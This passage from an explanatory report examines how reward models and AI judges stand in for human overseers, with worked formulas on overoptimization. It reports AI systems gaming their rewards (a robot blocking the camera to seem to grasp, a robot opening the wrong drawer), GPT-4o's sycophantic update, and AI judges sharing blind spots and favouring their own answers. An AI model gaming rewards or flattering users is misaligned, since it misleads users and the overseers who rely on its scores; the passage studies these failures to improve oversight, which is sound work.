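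Other organizations have started doing the same. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, had let its AI tool Copilot approve proposed changes as well as comment on them. PyTorch (2026), an open-source project for building neural networks, had announced its own version of RADAR in May. By November it was in use under the name GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). PyTorch planned to allow automatic approval only for maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the files being changed. The model replaces the second reviewer, but the person submitting the change is still someone the project trusts to judge it.

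## How does a reward model stand in for human raters, and where does it fail?

A reward model's mistakes can spread further than an approver's. When an approver wrongly allows a command, the agent runs that command once, whereas training changes the AI to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly. Developers accept this risk because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could rate.

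### From comparisons to scores

Christiano and colleagues found that people compare two outputs more consistently than they give marks. So raters choose the better output in each pair, and the reward model learns to give every output a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, and chess ratings use the same idea. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

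Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a loss, which training tries to keep small:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, so the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. If the next rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and that comparison changes the scores almost three times as much. If many people compare this pair and 73% of them choose A, the opposing changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1.

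The gap therefore reflects how reliably people prefer A, which can differ greatly from how much better A is. If 95% of raters choose a polite answer over a curt one, and 95% choose a safe answer over a dangerous one, the scores in both pairs end up about 2.9 points apart. Like the correlations in the bootstrapping studies, this loss does not depend on how much harm a mistake does.

The developer then trains the AI to earn high scores. Language models usually also get a penalty for moving away from the model they started as. In the standard version, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, training maximizes

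average score − λ × drift

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, then average over the outputs of the trained model. An AI that now always gives an answer it used to give one time in 50 has drifted by ln 50, or 3.9.

### Less than an hour for a backflip

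In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed that a reward model could be trained with little human work. Their raters, mostly contractors, needed three to five seconds per comparison. After 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched those that received the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent did better with human feedback than with the game's own points, because raters rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips that raters compared were confusing.

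OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour, while the robot practiced for the equivalent of 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips, but it produced a much less elegant backflip. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

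The researchers allowed for careless raters by assuming that 10% of answers were random. The model therefore never gives either choice less than a 5% chance, so one wrong click on an obvious pair can't change the scores much.

This doesn't help when raters are careful but can't tell what is happening. One robot being trained to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The reward model may have predicted the raters' judgments well, but the raters were wrong because they couldn't judge depth from the video. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as a guide.

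The reward model can also mispredict the raters' judgments, particularly once the agent's behavior has changed. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training in some runs and throughout training in others. A computer answered the comparisons using the true reward, so human error played no part. The reward models trained only on early comparisons did badly. In Pong, they sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so the same rally repeated forever. Early clips presumably showed many missed balls and few winning shots. Like the cloned pilots, the agent had reached situations missing from the training examples.

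### A good score that picks the worst answer

Training too hard against a learned score can make the score rise while the quality it stood for falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with only three possible outputs:

| Output | Share before training | True quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
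| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as length, that C has a lot of. It works well on ordinary outputs. It correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the untrained AI, because nearly all of these pairs consist of an A and a B.

With the drift penalty, the best the AI can do is to multiply each output's probability by e^(r/λ) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and stronger selection for the score. Gans gives the first and last rows below, and the formula gives the rest:

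| λ | Share of A, B and C | Drift | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77%, 19%, 4% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92%, 1%, 7% | 0.64 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77%, 0%, 23% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31%, 0%, 69% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Close to 0 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

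At first, training mostly replaces B with A, and quality improves. Once B is almost gone, the only way to raise the score further is to replace A with C, which scores 0.02 higher but is much worse. The average score rises with each row of the table, so someone watching only the score would see nothing wrong.

The same thing can happen without training. In best-of-n sampling, the AI produces n outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With n = 4, the chosen output's average quality in this example is 0.84. With n = 100, at least one output is a C 87% of the time, and the average quality falls to 0.47.

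### The scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models from the GPT-3 family. Measuring it with people would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a large reward model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used a small model's scores to select answers or to train a language model to produce them, and scored the results with the large model.

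With d as the square root of the drift, the large model's score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the errors reduce it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n sampling does best at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates per question. Its whole gain disappears at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning can go much further from the starting model because it doesn't depend on the model producing a rare answer by chance.

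Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the results well for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger AI didn't overoptimize more than a smaller one, but the researchers tried only two sizes. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

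Some newer methods train the AI directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments.

The 2022 curves didn't say how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked this out in September. They assume that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (a number here, unlike the function σ above), and prove that

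gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the drift allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The logarithm appears because the best of m random draws from a bell curve beats the average by at most σ√(2 ln m), which grows very slowly. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so they can't support a better choice than picking the best of those.

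Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and 1% of answers are relevant to a given question. The logarithm is then 8.7, and the gain can't exceed 4.2 standard deviations. Allowing a drift above 8.7 doesn't raise this limit but leaves more room for errors in the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 12%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of human raters, and recorded the best result each trained model achieved. The predicted √(ln M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these results when the labels were perfect, and about 95–96% when a third of them were wrong. For the smallest reward models, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

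### Why a decline isn't inevitable

These limits apply to the best achievable result, and whether quality falls after that depends on the reward model's errors. In one proof, Aouad and colleagues use a reward model that scores each answer at its expected quality given all the comparisons. With such a model, the average score of the chosen answers always equals their average quality, so raising one raises the other. In Gans's example, this kind of reward model would score C close to average until the data included enough comparisons involving C, and A would keep the highest score. Real reward models often give unfamiliar answers high scores without good evidence.

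Some errors are harmless. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them in the right order. Wahi also reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found that, depending on conditions, best-of-n sampling can improve quality steadily, improve it and then harm it, harm it from the start, or harm it and then improve it.

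Wahi illustrates some of this with five possible answers whose average quality starts at 0.31. One flawed score overrates two rare, bad answers. Under strong selection, average quality rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Another flawed score overrates a bad answer that is already common, and average quality falls from the start. The effect of a reward model's errors therefore depends on which answers they affect as well as how often they occur, and they matter most on answers that score higher than the ones they would replace.

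### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Rising average quality can also hide a growing problem. In the table for Gans's example, C grows from 2% to 7% of outputs while average quality is still improving. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in robots.

They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A reward model called Robometer watched the video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. After training on its scores, the robot opened the right drawer more often, but it also opened the wrong one more often:

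| Trained on | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's scores | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| The simulator's record of the middle drawer | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The simulator's record gave better results on both measures, so the reward model was at fault. A second reward model had the same problem.

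In the usual test, which compares one successful attempt with one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of the failures were easy to recognize because the robot had hardly moved anything. When the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same formula behind the table for Gans's example. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it competes with. Opening the wrong drawer mainly competed with attempts in which the robot achieved nothing, so it could become more common without scoring higher than opening the right one. Before training the robot on another task, stacking cubes, the researchers predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, the share of attempts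 in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, while the other two showed no such increase.

The problem also occurred on a physical robot arm, where training on Robometer's scores raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen only an improvement.

The researchers could fix this error without new labels. They edited the video to return every object the instruction didn't mention to its original place, then had Robometer score the result. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have done nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points in simulation and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. But the method requires a way to redraw the scene, and it works only for failures in which the robot moves something it shouldn't.

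### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't report a test of each change's effect.

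People decided to launch the model based on two kinds of evidence. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the same kind of feedback it had just used to train it. A model that had learned to please users would naturally do well on such a test.

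OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They weren't specifically checking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over these impressions.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later said that launching had been "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

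The testers had noticed something that no metric was designed to catch, which is a good argument for keeping people involved. But a single case can't show how reliable such impressions are, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

### Fresh labels

An obvious remedy, which the Pong experiment supports, is to keep asking people to compare the AI's latest outputs.

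Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the final quality rises by

β × d × ln k

The first few rounds therefore help most, and going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The formula assumes that every reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it, and they expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

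Fresh labels also can't correct the raters' own mistakes. The thumbs-up clicks in ChatGPT were real human judgments, but they probably made GPT-4o worse. More comparisons of the same misleading video wouldn't have taught the grasping robot to hold the object. The white lines helped because they let the raters see what the robot was doing.

### Penalties for drifting

The drift penalty keeps the AI close to its starting model, where the reward model has seen more examples. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. With it, the AI earned higher scores from the reward model for the same amount of drift, but the large model that stood in for people didn't rate its answers any higher. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

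Stopping at the right moment can still make a big difference, such as between a quality of 0.86 and one of 0.40 in Gans's example. But the learned score doesn't show when to stop, so developers need a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings held out of training. The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives a rough guide, since it implies that the drift allowed should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but nobody knows the value of p for a real set of questions.

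Wahi shows what a limit on drift can guarantee. Let w be the distance between the reward model's largest overestimate and its largest underestimate. The average gap between score and quality can then change by at most

w × √(drift/2)

In Gans's example, the score overrates C by 0.24 and underrates A by 0.28, so w is 0.52. A drift of 0.02 can change the gap by at most 0.05, but a drift of 2 could change it by as much as 0.52, which is more than the difference in quality between A and C. So the guarantee is useful only when the AI hardly changes.

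Even a small drift can be harmful if the reward model overrates something the AI already does often. The robots trained on Robometer's scores had drifted about as far from their starting point as robots trained on rewards that didn't cause the problem, so measuring drift wouldn't have revealed it.

Developers can also penalize a known symptom of overoptimization, such as excessive length. Reward models often favor long answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a correction for length. The correction changed the trade-off between drift and quality, but it didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

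### Groups of reward models

Developers can train several reward models and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, then when one scores an output too high, the others probably won't. Suppose three reward models give output C scores of 0.64, 0.50 and 0.45, and all three give A about 0.62. A would rank ahead of C on either the average or the lowest score.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of three reward models. They also used disagreement between the models to decide which clips people should compare, so that human time went to the most uncertain cases. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

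Aouad and colleagues later listed groups of reward models among the methods that can reduce the harm from overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, conclude in their title that groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An AI can still learn to exploit errors in a group's combined score.

As Wahi notes, using different evaluators doesn't guarantee that they make different errors. They may all overrate long answers or familiar phrases, and a model trained against the group will learn to exploit the biases they share. Shared biases are especially likely if the evaluators all learned from the same comparisons. Reward models trained on the ratings of the grasping robot, for example, would probably have agreed that it was holding the object.

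## What changes when the feedback comes from another AI?

Reward models replace human raters during training, but they usually learn from comparisons that people have made. With AI feedback, a language model makes those comparisons instead, or scores the outputs itself without a reward model. This is much cheaper, and developers can change what the AI rater looks for by editing its instructions. But human ratings give developers a signal from outside the system, and an AI rater may make the same mistakes as the AI in training.

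### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label answers as harmful. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. They started with a chatbot that had learned from human ratings only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything, including crimes.

In the first stage, this chatbot corrected its own answers. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then told it to point out anything harmful in that answer and rewrite it. The new version advised against the idea because it would invade the neighbor's privacy. They collected four rounds of rewriting for each of about 183,000 prompts, picking a principle at random each time, and trained a new model on the results. The chatbot's criticisms were often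 inaccurate, but the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another language model received both answers along with a principle, such as to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. It gave each answer a probability of being the better one. The researchers used these 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to build a reward model, then trained the new model on its scores.

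When the AI rater reasoned step by step before choosing between two answers, it was nearly certain about almost every pair, and chatbots trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the rater's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the formula that turns comparisons into scores, a probability of 99% puts two answers 4.6 points apart, while 60% puts them 0.4 apart. The limit therefore kept the rater's overconfidence from producing very large differences in reward.

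Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm, without much loss of helpfulness. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the chatbot trained on human labels was tested against a different standard from the one it had learned. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers only which answer was less harmful, and they often preferred evasive replies like "I can't answer that". In the new tests, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. But the mismatch is also an argument for written principles, because updating the human labels would have meant collecting them again.

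The AI-trained chatbot could also be overoptimized. After too much training, it could be too harsh, or add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions. The answers seemed to improve, although the researchers judged this only by reading them.

### AI raters against human raters

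Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison at Google. For each of three tasks, they trained a small language model on human comparisons and another copy on comparisons by a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large. People then judged the results:

| | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
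| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared a model trained on AI feedback with one trained on human feedback, they chose the AI-feedback model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. Only the difference in harmlessness was larger than chance could easily explain. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

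With the best instructions, the AI rater agreed with the human labels on 78% of summaries, while human raters agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. But the 78% covers only pairs for which the human rater felt confident. Those pairs are presumably easier, so the AI rater may still have been worse than a second person. It agreed with the human labels less often on helpfulness (69%) and harmlessness (72%).

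The AI labels produced the more harmless model even though they disagreed with the human labels in more than a quarter of cases. This may be because the AI rater applied its standard more consistently, as the models in the bootstrapping studies did. The people who rated the final answers may also have had a different standard from the people who supplied the labels.

Even a poor rater was useful. The smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries, yet people preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. Random mistakes largely cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, but consistent biases remain. For example, AI raters, especially small ones, tended to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by asking about every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

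The researchers also tried leaving out the reward model. The AI rater scored each new output from 1 to 10, and they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, so a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 gave 7.4. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained with a reward model based on the same small rater's judgments. One likely reason is that direct scoring avoids the outdated reward models that caused problems in Pong. On the helpfulness task, the rater was an exact copy of the model in training, and people still preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time.

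### Explaining the principles

Anthropic's first constitutions were lists of separate principles. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which is much longer and mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. Claude, its AI model, writes example conversations and answers based on the document and ranks possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions of Claude on this data.

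Askell and colleagues expect reasons to help in situations that no rule anticipates. They also worry that a model can learn unintended lessons from an unexplained rule. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their emotions, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about covering itself than about people's needs. But they acknowledge that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate, and they keep firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. With AI feedback, it is easier to check whether a rater followed a rule than whether it weighed several considerations well.

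OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions run out. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), the company admits that its current models don't fully meet the new version and is exploring ways to train models to internalize the principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes many of the new examples because several reasons support the same answer. Such examples can't teach a model or a reader which reason should take priority when they conflict.

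Developers also use AI raters with rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a computer can't simply check. If a user describes chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and -4 for suggesting an unproven remedy. An answer that does all three would score 4.

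Dawes recommended this division of labor, in which people choose the cues and a formula adds them up. But a rubric for an open-ended question can easily leave something out, and training then doesn't reward the AI for including it.

### Where people still come in

People chose the principles in 2022, though Bai and colleagues say the process was fairly ad hoc and that a wider group should redo it. For the 2026 constitution, Anthropic consulted outside experts and asked earlier versions of Claude for feedback. Its listed authors include "several Claude models", so AI now helps write the standard as well as apply it.

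The AI rater learns what a wise and ethical person would say mostly from the human writing it was first trained on, since a few short principles can't define this. Lee and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they added eight worked examples to the instructions for rating summaries, the rater's agreement with people fell from 77.4% to 69.8%, possibly because it could already do the task and the examples interfered.

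The first version of Constitutional AI also still used human ratings, both for the comparisons about helpfulness and in training the chatbot that corrected itself. Researchers also relied on people to find out whether AI feedback worked. Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the various chatbots, and the percentages in the Google study come from human judges.

The main gain is that people can read and debate the criteria, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and work out what criteria they imply. Automation also spares people some unpleasant work, such as trying to provoke a chatbot into saying vile things. But people can't tell from reading the criteria how a model will apply them to a particular case.

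AI feedback doesn't provide new information about what people think, whereas each human label provides a little, even if the rater is careless. An AI label adds only the model's interpretation of the case, based on its training and instructions, so if the model misinterprets a principle, more labels will repeat the error. Bai and colleagues also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people haven't observed thoroughly and that could fail in ways nobody foresaw.

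### When overseers make the same mistakes

A second overseer is valuable if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose that two overseers each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they both miss 10%, and the second adds nothing. In between,

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each overseer and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes:

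| Correlation between mistakes | Dangerous cases that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the mistakes of language models are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

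One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The questions were multiple choice, and the models are now old, but tests of newer models as judges suggest the same pattern.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of answers and asked which was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their mistakes averaged 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies didn't help much. Across six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

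The researchers convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.56, the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten judges made from five smaller models, with a correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges are equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but would have been wrong together on less than one item if their mistakes had been independent.

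Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the reference answers. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong and three judges were otherwise perfect, all three would appear to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 1. Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10% of the reference answers hardly changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges. But a few wrong reference answers would matter more for judges that are right 92% of the time.

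Different types of AI judge can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative for grading with rubrics. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort. Both kinds of judge gave lower grades than human raters. The models may have read the rubrics too literally, missed unwritten conventions, or avoided top grades. Some of the human raters also disagreed with each other.

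In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, weaker models made different mistakes from the leading ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weak judges to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% for just GPT, Claude and Grok. Adding independent judges helps little if they are inaccurate. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the mistakes of the human testers and the classifier were nearly independent (the published counts imply a correlation of about 0.09), yet the testers added almost nothing because they missed so much.

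Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialized in the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more when its mistakes were less like its supervisor's. This link was much weaker, but still present, after they accounted for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

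### Judges that favor their own answers

An AI judge can also be too generous to a model that makes similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge with no answer key marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer. As a result, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated stronger ones.

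Goel and colleagues found that the bias extends beyond a judge's own family. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which has an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The researchers caution that this correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

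Some models also seem to favor text because they wrote it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) tested three models, and each could tell its own text from other text more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at this, their preference for their own text rose or fell roughly in proportion.

This bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may be right. If a strong model writes the better answer 90% of the time, an unbiased judge would choose its answers 90% of the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes early studies for confusing such differences in quality with favoritism. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) adds that many studies used the same group of models to write the answers and to judge them, so each judge compared its own answers with those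 of a different set of models.

In the Google study, a model improved when it learned from its own scores, which shows that self-rating can work despite any such bias. But people judged that improvement. If the model had rated its own progress, higher scores could have meant either better answers or more answers of the kind it already scored highly.

### Can a model be the source of human values?

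The case for AI raters is strongest when the alternative is a tired person with a few seconds per answer. A capable model can read everything, judge consistently across thousands of cases, and perhaps predict people's considered judgments better than a hurried rater can. The harmlessness result from Lee and colleagues is at least consistent with this. Lee and colleagues still recommended treating trained human experts as the gold standard in fields like medicine and law, because an AI rater could pass on its biases and training could amplify them.

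Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who study ways of combining human and AI raters, give a different reason for keeping people involved. They argue that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. They accept that people can describe their values badly, especially under time pressure. But they think an AI's decision can't be in line with human values if nobody would endorse it, even under the best conditions for thinking about it. They suggest that people could deliberate over a series of questions, have an AI turn their answers into a draft constitution, and criticize the draft.

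In a reply, one reader doubted that better conditions would make people consistent, since their conclusions depend on what they have read and how someone presents the arguments. The reader wanted AI to learn an idea of human values that allows for this inconsistency. A committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that could accurately predict its verdict could act on the prediction without the committee having to meet. The reader thought this might even be safer, because an AI could manipulate a real committee. Acting on predicted verdicts resembles Christiano's counterfactual overseer, but without the occasional consultation that tests the predictions.

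Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know whether the predictions were accurate. Somebody would have to keep comparing them with real human answers, because values change. A model might also behave differently once it is in use. Bridgers and colleagues agreed that people could do less if the checks went well.

The disagreement is smaller than it first seems. If the right answer is whatever people would say on reflection, people set the standard even when a model predicts their answers, and they don't need to rate every case. But checking the predictions requires answers from people, which more AI judges can't provide. On a set of comparisons about safety, GPT, Claude and Grok matched the reference labels only 71% of the time, and the correlation between their mistakes was 0.60. The models may share a blind spot, or the labels may be wrong, and a vote among the models can't show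 which.

The reader's point about inconsistency also applies to a predicted committee. If a real committee's verdict depends on who belongs to it and what they read first, so does the prediction, and somebody has to make those choices before the AI can predict anything. Anthropic doesn't leave such matters to Claude's judgment alone. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight even when Claude is confident in its own ethical reasoning, because imperfect training may have given Claude harmful values or mistaken views.

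## How can anyone tell whether a learned overseer is good enough?

Developers who want to replace human overseers with a model usually start by checking how often the two agree. Like accuracy, agreement is misleading when dangerous cases are rare, because an overseer that approves everything will agree with a careful human nearly every time.

### Agreement beyond chance

A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, P_o, with P_e, the agreement that two raters would reach by luck if each kept their usual mix of answers but gave them out at random:

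κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than luck would produce. Suppose three overseers each judge the same 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, and a tester compares them with a human who is always right:

| Dangerous commands missed | Harmless commands blocked | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 99% | 0.49 |
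| 0 | 200 | 98% | 0.49 |

The first overseer, which approves everything, gets a low kappa. But kappa counts every disagreement equally, so an overseer that misses half the dangers can score the same as one that misses none. Anyone testing an overseer that blocks actions therefore also needs its miss rate and false-alarm rate.

A judge that marks every answer a little too low can correlate highly with experts and still give the wrong score most of the time. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 language models score 1,994 answers that three experts had also scored. The scores from 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, but only 27 of those models also agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80).

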